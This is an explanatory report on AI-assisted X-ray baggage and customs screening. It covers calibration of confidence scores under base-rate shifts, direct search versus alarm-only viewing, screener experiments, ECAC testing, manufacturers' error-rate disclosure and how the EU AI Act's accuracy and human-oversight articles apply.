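A confidence figure helps people weigh a suggestion only if it matches how often such suggestions are right. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested what happens when the figure is too high or too low. They asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs. Participants first chose an answer, then saw an AI's suggestion with a confidence percentage and could change their answer. In every group the AI was right 70% of the time, but its average stated confidence was 60% in one group, 70% in another and 80% in a third.

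| Average stated confidence | Gain in participants' accuracy | Participants who judged the confidence correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 6.5 points | 29% |
| 70% (correct) | 11.9 points | not comparable |
| 80% (too high) | 7.2 points | 26% |

An error of ten percentage points in the stated confidence removed about 40% of the benefit. People who saw inflated figures accepted more wrong suggestions (41%, compared with 28% when the figures were correct), and people who saw figures that were too low rejected more correct ones. Most participants in both groups believed the figures were about right.

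In a second experiment with another 126 people, the researchers disclosed whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident, and gave feedback during a practice phase. About three-quarters of the participants with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions from the overconfident AI, but they also trusted it less and rejected more of its correct ones. Their overall results did not improve significantly. Correcting the confidence figures before showing them therefore seems safer than adding a warning.

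### What "Danger" means when one bag in 1,000 holds a forbidden item

Even figures that are correct in the laboratory become wrong if the base rate changes. In Zhou's experiment, 30% of the images contained a forbidden item. The table below applies the 90% machine to 100,000 bags, 100 of which contain a forbidden item. The figures for the two lowest grades are rough because Zhou rounded the original counts to whole images.

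| Message | Bags with a forbidden item | Harmless bags | Share with a forbidden item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way "Danger" | 90 | 9,990 | 1 in 112 |
| Graded "Danger" | 80 | 4,281 | 1 in 55 |
| Graded "Warning" | 10 | 5,709 | 1 in 570 |
| Graded "Possible safe" | 7 | 9,990 | 1 in 1,500 |
| Graded "Safe" | 3 | 79,920 | 1 in 24,000 |

The machine would still classify about 90% of all bags correctly, but only about 0.9% of its two-way alarms would be correct. Zhou's students learned that a graded "Danger" meant the system had detected a forbidden item and was confident, but in this setting about 98% of those messages would be false. After a few weeks, screeners might treat "Danger" much as the chemical plant students treated yellow warnings. No experiment has tested likelihood alarms at such a low base rate, so the formats may not rank the same at a checkpoint as they did at a 30% base rate.

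Raising the threshold could make 80% of "Danger" messages right at this base rate, but the machine would then give the message for only about five of the 100 bags with forbidden items.

The grades would still put the bags in a useful order. A bag marked "Danger" is about 18 times as likely as the average bag to contain a forbidden item, and that ratio would barely change if the base rate fell further. Customs officers who opened only the "Danger" bags would find 80 of the 100 forbidden items. If they also opened the "Warning" bags, they would find ten more, with about 570 needless searches for each one. Labels such as "search first" and "search next" would describe these grades more accurately than words that suggest certainty.

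A system that displays percentages needs a correction. If the base rate changes but the two kinds of bag otherwise look the same as before, the correct odds are

new odds = stated odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds).

A score of 80% that was correct at Zhou's base rate of 30% would fall to 0.9% at one bag in 1,000.

Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, tested this kind of correction on 30 medical image tasks. The programs' scores matched reality less well as the class proportions moved further from those in the development data. Temperature scaling, the most popular recalibration method, did not solve the problem. It divides every score by the same number, on a scale where zero means a probability of 50%, so a score of 50% stays at 50% however rare the target becomes. The researchers added a term that shifts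 all the scores and fitted it using an estimate of the new base rate, which kept the error close to zero.

Their method needs no new labelled images, but it does need the estimate. They tested it only up to a ratio of ten to one between the most and least common class, far below the 999 to one in the example above. Of the 53 publications they reviewed that used the same image collections, only one mentioned recalibration.

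Calibration alone does not make a score useful. A machine that gave every bag a probability of 0.1% would be perfectly calibrated in this example but would not help anyone choose between bags. A calibrated and useful machine would show figures such as 1.8% for "Danger" and 0.2% for "Warning". Nobody has tested whether screeners take a 1.8% chance of a forbidden item seriously, or whether they work better with a priority label.

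Customs services could check the grades against their own inspection records by counting the finds in each grade. A rough estimate requires about 15 finds, so officers would have to open about 800 "Danger" bags and 8,600 "Warning" bags, picked at random within each grade.

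## Letting the machine decide which bags screeners see

A graded alarm leaves the decision to the screener, but an airport can also automate part of it. With direct search, every flagged bag goes to a trace test or manual search, and no screener can clear it from the image. With alarm-only viewing, screeners see only the images of flagged bags. Researchers call both "automated decision", although an airport can adopt one without the other.

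According to a toolkit from ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, many screening machines rely on a screener for the final decision. Explosives detection systems and automated prohibited items detection systems (APIDS) can also work without a screener. APIDS recognise guns, knives and other objects mainly by their shape.

### Direct search and alarm-only viewing compared

Suppose 100,000 bags pass through a checkpoint and 100 of them contain a prohibited item. The machine has a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%. Screeners viewing flagged images reject 80% of the bags with an item and 20% of the harmless ones. When viewing unflagged images, they reject 50% of the bags with an item and 2% of the harmless ones. The table assumes that a search always finds the item.

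| Arrangement | Images viewed | Items found | Items missed | Harmless bags searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners see every image and can clear alarms | 100,000 | 77 | 23 | 2,897 |
| Direct search; screeners see the unflagged images | 94,915 | 95 | 5 | 6,893 |
| Alarm-only viewing; screeners can clear alarms | 5,085 | 72 | 28 | 999 |
| Direct search; nobody sees the unflagged images | 0 | 90 | 10 | 4,995 |

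In the first row, direct search finds 18 more items than the usual arrangement because screeners can no longer clear a flagged bag by mistake. It also adds 3,996 needless searches, or 222 for each extra item found.

With alarm-only viewing, screeners view 95% fewer images and travellers avoid 1,898 needless searches. But all ten of the machine's misses get through, including five that screeners would have caught. The table may slightly understate how well this arrangement works, because one viewed image in 57 contains a prohibited item instead of one in 1,000, and screeners who see more real items may look more carefully.

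The best threshold also depends on the arrangement. In the first section's example, lowering the threshold until 20% of harmless bags set off an alarm raised the hit rate from 90% to 98%. With alarm-only viewing, this would cut the machine's misses from ten to two, and screeners would still skip 80% of the images. With direct search, staff would have to search almost 20,000 harmless bags.

Searching a bag takes much longer than looking at its image. An undated presentation published by ALERT, an explosives research centre at Northeastern University, gives an estimate of the workload for 400 million checked bags a year in the United States. Scanners would flag about 100 million of them. Screeners would look at the image of each flagged bag for about 20 seconds and clear half of them, and each of the others would need about four minutes in the inspection room. On these figures, sending every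 flagged bag straight to a search would save about 560,000 hours of looking at images but add 3.3 million hours of searching.

Screeners already normally view only the checked-baggage images that trigger an alarm. With cabin baggage, however, CASRA's *Science & Security* (2020) explains that they have to search the whole image, because a passenger could use a knife or gun during the flight.

### Experiments with explosives alarms

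Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018), in *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, compared direct search, on-screen alarm resolution and screening without automation. They ran two experiments with screeners from two international airports, who differed in experience and familiarity with automated aids.

Direct search gave the best detection. It led to slightly more false alarms than the other arrangements, but the researchers considered the increase acceptable for an airport. Experienced screeners were already good at finding complete bombs without help, but the machine substantially helped those with less than a year in the job.

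Sterchi's doctoral thesis, *Human factors in X-ray image inspection of passenger Baggage* (2019), reports that alarms screeners could overrule improved only the detection of complete bombs, and only among inexperienced screeners. Detection of bare explosives improved only when screeners could not overrule the alarm. This fits the later experiment with three detection systems, in which screeners dismissed about half of the standard system's correct alarms on bare explosives.

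In the thesis's computer simulation of a checkpoint, fewer bags got through per hour as the machine's false alarm rate rose, although resolving alarms quickly helped. An airport that introduces direct search therefore needs a quick second test as well as a good detector.

Leaving laptops and other electronics in bags speeds up the queue but makes the images harder to judge. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, studied the effect on 98 airport screeners, whom they randomly assigned to three groups:

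- One group saw electronic devices in separate trays and had no help.
- Another saw the devices in trays, with red frames from a simulated explosives detector.
- The third had the same help but saw the devices inside bags.

Each screener judged 384 images, of which 16 contained a bomb and 32 a gun or knife. The detector flagged 12 of the 16 bombs (a hit rate of 75%) and gave 34 false alarms (a false alarm rate of about 9%), so only 26% of its alarms were correct.

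The researchers told the screeners the detector's hit rate and false alarm rate before the test, and gave them 56 practice images with feedback. The screeners still cleared 42% of the correct alarms when devices were in trays and 54% when they were in bags. Every group with the detector received the figures, so the experiment can't show whether they helped.

Screeners also missed most of the bombs that the detector had not flagged (60% of those in trays and 82% of those in bags). Huegli and colleagues attribute this to screeners relying too much on the detector. But the images were also difficult, and screeners might have missed many of these bombs even without a detector.

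The researchers recommend direct search, but none of the groups worked that way. One can estimate its effect from the published averages by assuming that a search finds every bomb and that screeners treat unflagged images as before.

| Arrangement | Bombs found | Harmless images rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 75% | 9% |
| Devices in trays, screeners can clear alarms | 54% | 9% |
| Devices in trays, direct search | 85% | 17% |
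| Devices in bags, screeners can clear alarms | 39% | 3% |
| Devices in bags, direct search | 80% | 12% |

When screeners could clear alarms, they and the detector together found fewer bombs than the detector would have found alone. For bags containing electronic devices, searching every bag that set off the alarm would roughly double the hit rate, but staff would have to search 12% of harmless bags instead of 3%. That is more than the 5% CASRA considers feasible without extra staff, but less than the 20% it considers impractical.

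The estimate for devices in bags may be too optimistic. Experts placed the red frames by hand, and the researchers set the detector's hit rate at 75% in both conditions. A real detector might do worse when devices are inside bags. Each screener also saw only four unflagged bombs, so the figures for those are less certain than for flagged ones.

The same results suggest that if screeners had seen only the flagged images, they would have missed about ten more of every 100 bombs in trays and four or five more of every 100 in bags. They would have missed a far larger share of guns and knives, because the detector did not check for them and screeners found most of them unaided.

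### "Reject-priority" and "clear-priority"

*Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system* (2025) compares the two arrangements on 33,819 X-ray images from airport checkpoints. The researchers work for an institute of China's Ministry of Public Security and a company in Beijing. Under their "reject-priority" strategy, the machine's rejections are final and inspectors review the bags it clears, as in direct search. Under "clear-priority", the machine's clearances are final and inspectors review the bags it rejects, as in alarm-only viewing.

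More than 100 inspectors had already cleared or rejected the bags as part of their normal work. The researchers ran their detection program on the same images, asked an expert to review the decisions, and calculated what each strategy would have produced if it had been used.

The researchers define the false alarm rate as the share of rejected bags that are harmless. The table instead gives the share of harmless bags that were rejected, to match the definition used so far.

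| Method | Contraband found | Harmless bags rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors alone | 90.3% | 4.9% |
| Machine alone | 96.1% | 19.7% |
| Reject-priority | 100% | 22.6% |
| Clear-priority, as published | 96.1% | 1.9% |
| Clear-priority, recalculated | 86.3% | 1.9% |

Reject-priority reaches 100% because it can miss only bags that both the inspector and the machine clear, and the researchers counted all 19,495 of those as harmless. The expert worked from images, and nobody opened these bags to check.

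A standard method for estimating unseen cases suggests that some contraband did get through. The inspectors and the machine both found 7,448 items. The inspectors alone found another 339, and the machine alone another 840. If their errors were independent, the number that both missed would be about

339 × 840 / 7,448 = 38.

That would put the hit rate at 99.6%, which is still excellent. But an item that is hard for a person to recognise may also be hard for the machine, in which case they would have missed more than 38.

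The published figure for clear-priority contains a more serious error. The machine correctly rejected 840 bags that the inspectors had cleared. Under the strategy's rule, the inspector's decision is final for these bags, so they should count as misses. The researchers counted them as finds, even though they used the inspectors' decisions to remove the machine's false alarms. Applying the rule consistently gives 7,448 finds out of 8,627, or 86.3%, so clear-priority would have missed more than the inspectors did alone.

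The strategy would still save a lot of work. Inspectors spent 11,928 minutes on all the images. The researchers estimate that screening would take 7,328 minutes with reject-priority and 4,734 with clear-priority. These estimates assume that every image takes the average time, but inspectors might need longer for those the machine has rejected.

About a quarter of the bags contained something that inspectors should have rejected. Most of these items were power banks, cosmetics, liquids, lighters and lithium batteries. Knives were among the rare categories that together made up 1.6% of the inspectors' rejections. The machine was worse than the inspectors at finding rare items. The study is therefore better evidence about routine restrictions on hand luggage than about weapons. It did not measure the detection of explosives separately.

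It also can't show how inspectors would behave if the machine had already sorted the bags. They might pay less attention to images the machine had cleared, or start to dismiss its alarms. CASRA's *Experiment on how APIDS affect image analysis* (2025) describes a related eye-tracking study of how long screeners look at threats with and without automated detection. CASRA had not finished analysing the data when it announced the study in June 2025.

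### European tests of prohibited-item detection

An airport needs software that looks for weapons as well as explosives before it can safely stop showing screeners the unflagged cabin bags. In Europe, laboratories test such software for the European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), an intergovernmental organisation. ECAC's *Common Evaluation Process (CEP) of security equipment* says the tests measure equipment against common performance standards. Equipment that passes is automatically eligible for EU approval and an "EU Stamp". ECAC stresses that it does not approve or certify equipment itself, and that this remains the responsibility of each country's aviation security authority.

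In its list of 28 July 2026, ECAC (2026) names two developers whose software meets APIDS Standard 1. SeeTrue's software works with a scanner from Analogic and Rapiscan, and Smiths Detection's works with its own HI-SCAN 6040 CTiX. The entries date from January and April 2026. ECAC specifies the scanner, software version and trays because each result applies only to the configuration tested. It publishes no hit rate or false alarm rate for either system.

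Smiths Detection (2026) called its result "ECAC certification" and said the result cleared the way for alarm-only screening at checkpoints. The company already had national approvals in the Netherlands and Germany. It says alarm-only viewing significantly reduces image review, but gives no error rates.

A pass shows that a system met the required minimum, but not how far it exceeded it. This matters more with alarm-only viewing than when screeners see every image. Suppose two systems pass the same test, one with a hit rate of 90% and the other with 98%. The first would let through ten of every 100 prohibited items without anyone looking at them, and the second only two.

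APIDS Standard 1 does not replace the test for explosives detection, for which ECAC has separate standards. According to CASRA's *Report on Commercial AI Systems* (2023), EU rules let APIDS clear bags without a person only if the airport makes sure that the bags meet the requirements of its explosives detector. With some detectors, for example, passengers have to take out large electronics and liquids first. The newest CT scanners have no such requirement.

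The two detectors raise more false alarms than either would alone. If each wrongly flags 5% of harmless bags and they err independently, together they flag 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, of harmless bags, so screeners would see about one image in ten.

An airport could treat alarms based on shape differently from alarms for explosives. A screener can often see whether a marked object is a knife or an umbrella, so it makes sense for screeners to resolve shape alarms on screen. The experiments suggest that alarms for explosives should lead directly to a search. If 9.75 of every 100 harmless bags are flagged, five would then go to a search and screeners would have to judge the other 4.75 on screen.

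Airports would also need a new way to check for misses. Threat image projection tests screeners only on images they view, so if an airport stopped showing them unflagged images, their scores would not measure what the machine misses. Staff would have to send test bags through the scanner, or run images with known contents through the software, and count how many the machine fails to flag.

### The new system at Maastricht Aachen Airport

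On 1 July 2026, Maastricht Aachen Airport in the Netherlands became the first in the world to use a new AI-driven system for hold baggage, according to Passenger Terminal Today's *Maastricht Aachen Airport becomes first in the world*. The system uses a dual-energy CT scanner from Smiths Detection. ECAC has evaluated the hardware and algorithms. An additional AI layer can learn to detect new materials without hardware changes.

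The system can handle more than 1,800 bags an hour. The companies expect it to detect more and give fewer false alarms, but they have published no figures for either. International Airport Review reports both improvements but doesn't give rates or name the equipment used for comparison.

At 1,800 harmless bags an hour, each percentage point of the false alarm rate means 18 more alarms an hour. If screeners take 20 seconds to resolve each one, as ALERT assumed for US airports, cutting the rate from 20% to 10% would save an hour of work for every hour the system runs, or one full-time screener at busy periods. Cutting it from 6% to 5% would save only six minutes per hour.

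The AI system may not change who makes the decision. Screeners of hold baggage already usually see only flagged bags, and neither article describes a new way of resolving alarms at Maastricht. Better software would change which bags the screeners see, and how many.

The algorithms that Passenger Terminal Today calls "self-learning" probably don't change after every bag. ECAC's results apply only to a tested configuration. In CASRA's 2023 survey, no APIDS manufacturer planned to let its software adapt while in use. CASRA explains that, because almost all bags are harmless, software that kept learning might learn never to raise an alarm. Manufacturers instead planned to collect feedback, improve the software and have it certified again if necessary.

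### What manufacturers disclose

CASRA's report was part of a project funded by the Swiss civil aviation office. CASRA surveyed manufacturers of commercial systems but did not run its own performance tests. The report covers ten companies, although the information on Rapiscan and Smiths Detection came from an earlier survey in 2021.

Only three of the ten disclosed anything about their error rates in the public table:

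| Manufacturer | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nuctech | 85–98% | Below 5% |
| Rapiscan | At least 80–90%, depending on the item | Below 10% |
| Smiths Detection | "High and at least comparable to human operators" | Below 10% |

SeeTrue, which like Smiths Detection now has a system on ECAC's list, disclosed neither its hit rate nor its false alarm rate. According to CASRA's summary, reported hit rates were above 80% for almost all kinds of item and often above 90%. False alarm rates ranged from almost zero to 10% and averaged below 5%.

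Readers can't use these figures to rank the companies, because each company chose its own test items. Some companies tested their software on real images of baggage, while others also used artificial images made by inserting a prohibited item into a picture of a harmless bag.

A few companies named harmless objects that their software could misidentify. One said metal pens and e-cigarettes could look like folded knives, and another said its software had mistaken mobile phones for power banks. Most systems did not show screeners how confident the software was in an alarm unless the airport changed the settings.

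More figures are public for explosives detectors than for APIDS. Huegli and colleagues cite hit rates of 75–90% and false alarm rates of 6–20% for cabin-baggage detectors that meet the European C2 standard. These ranges describe a class of equipment, so an airport can't use them to work out how often its own detector will be wrong.

The EU-funded study that called for clearer testing standards, published on 26 February 2026, also found that manufacturers' claims about detecting weapons were still hard to verify independently. According to the EU Global Threats programme, the researchers want the tests to be updated regularly on the advice of specialists in firearms trafficking. If a test never changed, a system could score well on it by recognising weapons from ten years ago.

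The study also proposes a European library of X-ray images and other sensor data for training and testing software. If every manufacturer had to use the same test images, buyers could compare the error rates of their products directly. The library would have to keep the test images separate from the training images, because software trained on the test images would score better on them than on new ones.

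## What the rules say about disclosing error rates

Manufacturers of baggage-screening software don't have to disclose their error rates unless a law or contract requires it. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, requires accuracy figures for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Most software that looks for prohibited items in bags seems to fall outside this requirement, and the deadlines for the systems it does cover have not yet passed.

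### Accuracy figures and human oversight

Article 15 of the Act requires a high-risk system to be appropriately accurate throughout its life. The provider, usually the manufacturer, must state the system's level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe known circumstances that could reduce the system's accuracy and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people. The instructions go to the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer.

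Neither article sets a minimum accuracy or prescribes a metric, so a provider could comply by reporting a figure that means little. Suppose a manufacturer tests two systems on 500 bags with contraband and 500 harmless ones. The first system misses 50 of the bags with contraband and gives no false alarms. The second finds all 500 but also flags 50 harmless bags. Both are 95% accurate. In a customs hall where 100 of 100,000 bags hold contraband, the first would find 90 of them and flag no harmless bags. The second would find all 100 but also flag 9,990 harmless bags. Customs officers therefore need the hit rate and the false alarm rate separately.

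Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers to enable the people who oversee a system to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. Overseers should also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) reprint the article in full in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*

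The article doesn't mention the tendency to trust the machine too little, although the screeners in the experiments often dismissed correct alarms. A briefing that warned screeners only against trusting the machine too much could lead them to dismiss more correct alarms.

Direct search improves detection because screeners can't clear an alarm from the image. That also seems to conflict with the power to override, but Article 14 applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the employee who searches the bag still decides whether it is safe. Alarm-only viewing is harder to reconcile with the article, because screeners see only the images that raise an alarm and so can't correct a miss.

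### Which baggage systems the Act covers

Aviation security equipment has its own EU law, Regulation 300/2008, which the AI Act lists in Section B of *Annex I*. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to high-risk systems under the laws in that section, and Articles 13 to 15 are not among them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, kept this arrangement.

Airport scanners are still not entirely exempt. Article 102, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 102 Amendment to Regulation (EC) No 300/2008*, adds a sentence to the aviation security law. When the EU adopts detailed rules on approving and using security equipment with AI, the requirements for high-risk systems "shall be taken into account". This binds the people who write the rules, not the manufacturer or the airport. Under the amending regulation, the laws in Section B are expected to adopt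 equivalent requirements "in due course", with a deadline of August 2028 for machinery but none for aviation security.

Customs and border systems come under Annex III, which lists high-risk uses of AI. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how it would interpret the list. They are a consultation draft from May 2026, and guidelines of this kind are not binding. Under the draft, software that gives a traveller a risk score from personal history, travel patterns and watch lists is high-risk if border guards use the score to choose people for further checks, even if a person makes the final decision.

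Software that only detects objects, such as weapons or suspicious parcels, generally falls outside the law enforcement category. The draft does not mention drugs in suitcases, but the same reasoning should apply, because the software assesses a bag's contents, not a person. An example about vehicles supports this. If software flags a car for a technical inspection and guards then routinely check the passengers, the software has still assessed only the car. In another example, health measures for everyone on a particular flight also fall outside the border category, because the system does not single anyone out. By analogy, deciding to scan all suitcases from one flight would not be a risk assessment of each passenger.

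BAG-INTEL is a harder case because it was designed to combine X-ray images with booking and police data. The Commission wants to treat such combinations as one system, so that developers can't avoid the rules by splitting a system into parts. BAG-INTEL might therefore count as high-risk even though Eid's algorithm for combining the evidence contains no AI. In one of the draft's examples, AI software produces general statistics and an ordinary rule-based program applies them to named travellers. The combination is high-risk, although neither part is on its own.

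The owner's data helps determine BAG-INTEL's final score, and a search for drugs is a search for evidence of a crime. Both facts count against the argument that the score describes a suitcase and has no bearing on whether its owner may enter the country. The draft treats customs authorities as law enforcement when they detect customs-related crimes but not when they carry out administrative checks, such as checks on duties. The same software could therefore be high-risk when it helps find drug couriers but not when it helps collect tax.

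| System | Do Articles 13 to 15 apply? |
|---|---|
| Explosives or weapons detection in airport security | Not directly; EU rule-makers must take them into account |
| Risk scores for individual travellers | Yes, from 2 December 2027 |
| Software that only recognises contraband in images of bags | Probably not |
| Bag scores that combine images with data about the owner | Probably, if used to detect crimes |

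As of December 2026, no provider has to comply with Articles 13 to 15. These articles were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed the date to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply to high-risk systems covered by Annex I from 2 August 2028, although this date matters little for airport scanners.

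Systems already on the market need to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. These terms cover every unit of a model, including those sold later. If a manufacturer sold the first unit of a traveller-scoring system before December 2027 and had not changed the design, a customs service could buy the system in 2029 and not receive the required accuracy figures until the following year.

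Article 4 already applies to contraband software outside the high-risk categories. It requires providers and deployers to support their staff's "AI literacy", but since July 2026 it has stated that they don't have to guarantee any particular level of it. A customs service could probably comply by giving staff a general course on AI that never mentioned how often its own scanner was wrong.

### The case for secrecy

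Authorities have a reason to keep detection rates secret. A smuggler or attacker would learn the average chance of being caught from a published rate, and separate rates for each type of item or scanner could show where that chance is lowest. Publishing a high rate might deter some people, but if an authority published only its good results, readers could infer that the missing ones were bad.

The argument for secrecy is strongest for explosives, because a single miss can be catastrophic and an attacker has few chances to learn how well the scanners work. Organised smugglers who send many couriers can already estimate from their own losses how often officers stop them. Secrecy also shields poorly performing systems from criticism.

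Secrecy is also much easier to justify for hit rates than for false alarm rates. Two of the systems that Hügli and colleagues simulated had the same false alarm rate, but one found nearly three times as many explosives as the other, so the false alarm rate alone would not have revealed which one detected more.

The AI Act does not require providers to publish all the accuracy figures they disclose. Providers have to register most Annex III systems in an EU database, but systems for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a section closed to the public. Even the entries in that section omit the instructions for use, which contain the accuracy figures.

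### What to tell screeners, auditors and travellers

Screeners need to know how often alarms are right (the positive predictive value, or PPV), how often unflagged bags contain a planted item, and which harmless objects commonly trigger alarms. They have the strongest claim to this information because they act on the alarms, although experiments have not yet established how much it helps them. An airport employs many screeners, so it should assume that anything it tells them may leak. But screeners don't need a hit rate for each type of explosive to decide what to do with a flagged bag, and a PPV based mostly on planted images would be of little use to an attacker.

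Auditors need much more, including hit rates for each type of item, the number and origin of the test bags, the threshold, and how false alarms are distributed among travellers. Without these details, nobody can check a manufacturer's claims or find out whether the same people are stopped on every trip. There are few auditors, and they can work under confidentiality rules.

The amended Article 77 gives bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, access to documentation kept under the Act. They request it from the national authority that supervises AI products, which must obtain it from the provider or deployer if necessary. This will help with traveller risk scores, but much less with software that only recognises contraband, because the Act doesn't require that software's provider to document its error rates.

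Travellers have a claim to know how many bags officers open and how many of those contain something prohibited. If a customs service reports that it opened 5,085 bags in a year and found contraband in 90, the public can calculate a PPV of 1.8% and debate whether the searches are worthwhile. A smuggler still can't work out the hit rate, because the total number of bags with contraband is unknown. The rate would be 90% if there were 100 such bags and 9% if there were 1,000. An annual total is safer than figures for each route or week, which would reveal more about where officers concentrate their searches.

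For explosives, even a total might mislead people, because searches can be entirely justified even when the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged bags that contain explosives, is close to zero. An airport could publish its false alarm rate instead, so passengers could judge how likely they are to be searched for no reason.

### Dutch customs and the public algorithm register

The Netherlands has a public register in which government bodies describe their algorithms. Dutch Customs promises that its entries will explain what each algorithm does, what data it uses, what risks it carries and how customs deals with them, but it does not promise error rates. Its page has more than 40 short summaries covering goods and declarations, from fireworks and timber to stolen vehicles. None describes the selection of passengers' suitcases or gives an error rate.

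Dutch Customs' *Detection of product safety risks in customs declarations on entry and import* doesn't state an error rate either, though a full entry has more room for figures. The algorithm, in use since 2009, consists of if-then rules. If a shipment has an abnormal weight, for example, an employee looks at the declaration and decides whether to start an inspection. A second officer checks each set of rules before customs uses it, and customs reviews each set every year. The entry's impact assessment field is empty.

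Customs also counts how many declarations match each set of rules and monitors complaints that a set flags too many, but neither measures the error rate. If 10,000 declarations match, 5,000 of them could contain violations, or only 50, and only the inspection results can show which. Complaints come from companies that customs has stopped, so they can reveal false positives but rarely misses. If customs also reported the number of inspections and the number of violations found, readers could calculate a PPV without customs revealing the rules.

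### Human review in customs

The World Customs Organization's *The Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Customs* (2025) recommends that officers review and validate AI suggestions. China Customs funded the report, which carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily reflect the WCO's official position. The report argues that officers understand circumstances a model may miss, such as an unexpected political event, and can explain a decision when a neural network can't. Officers remain responsible for decisions, although the report calls liability for AI-driven decisions an open question. It also recognises that human review can introduce its own bias or corruption, and calls for an integrity policy to limit this.

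The chapter on human review does not mention giving officers the system's error rates or testing whether their review improves its decisions. It also calls for them to notice bias in the system, which is difficult for someone who sees one case at a time. An officer who opens a harmless suitcase, for example, cannot know that the same traveller was stopped on the last five trips.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, in which a person corrects individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which specialists look for patterns across many cases. A customs service needs both, and the two groups need different figures. The paper also warns that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. A screener blamed for missing a knife in a bag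 whose image the system never displayed would be in that position.

### Testing whether oversight works

Langer and colleagues describe two ways to check compliance with Article 14. An auditor with a checklist might ask whether the overseers have had training, whether anyone has warned them about automation bias, and whether there is a stop button. This is cheap, but an organisation can pass even if its overseers catch no errors. An auditor could instead have people oversee the system for a while and measure whether they notice its mistakes and override the outputs they should. Such tests are expensive and require expertise in psychology, and their results may not apply to another workplace or a later version of the software. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by running an experiment when a checklist leaves doubts.

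The baggage-screening experiment with electronic devices in trays or bags already gives reason to doubt the checklist. The screeners who had a detector knew its error rates and had practised with it, so an auditor could have ticked the boxes for information and training. Yet they found fewer bombs with the detector than it would have found alone. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it reduces harm, and by that standard this oversight failed.

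An airport could test a disclosure with the threat images it already inserts into screeners' work. It would choose half the screeners at random, tell them how often alarms are right, and give the others the usual briefing. It would then compare how many correct alarms each group followed. If the usual figure is 50% and the airport wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60%, each group has to judge about

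(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² = 384

correct alarms. With 12 such alarms per screener, that means 32 screeners in each group. The real number would be higher, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other and are not independent.

The airport would also have to count the false alarms that each group followed. If it counted only correct alarms, a briefing that led screeners to reject every flagged bag would get a perfect score, but so would an instruction to search every flagged bag, which discloses no figures.
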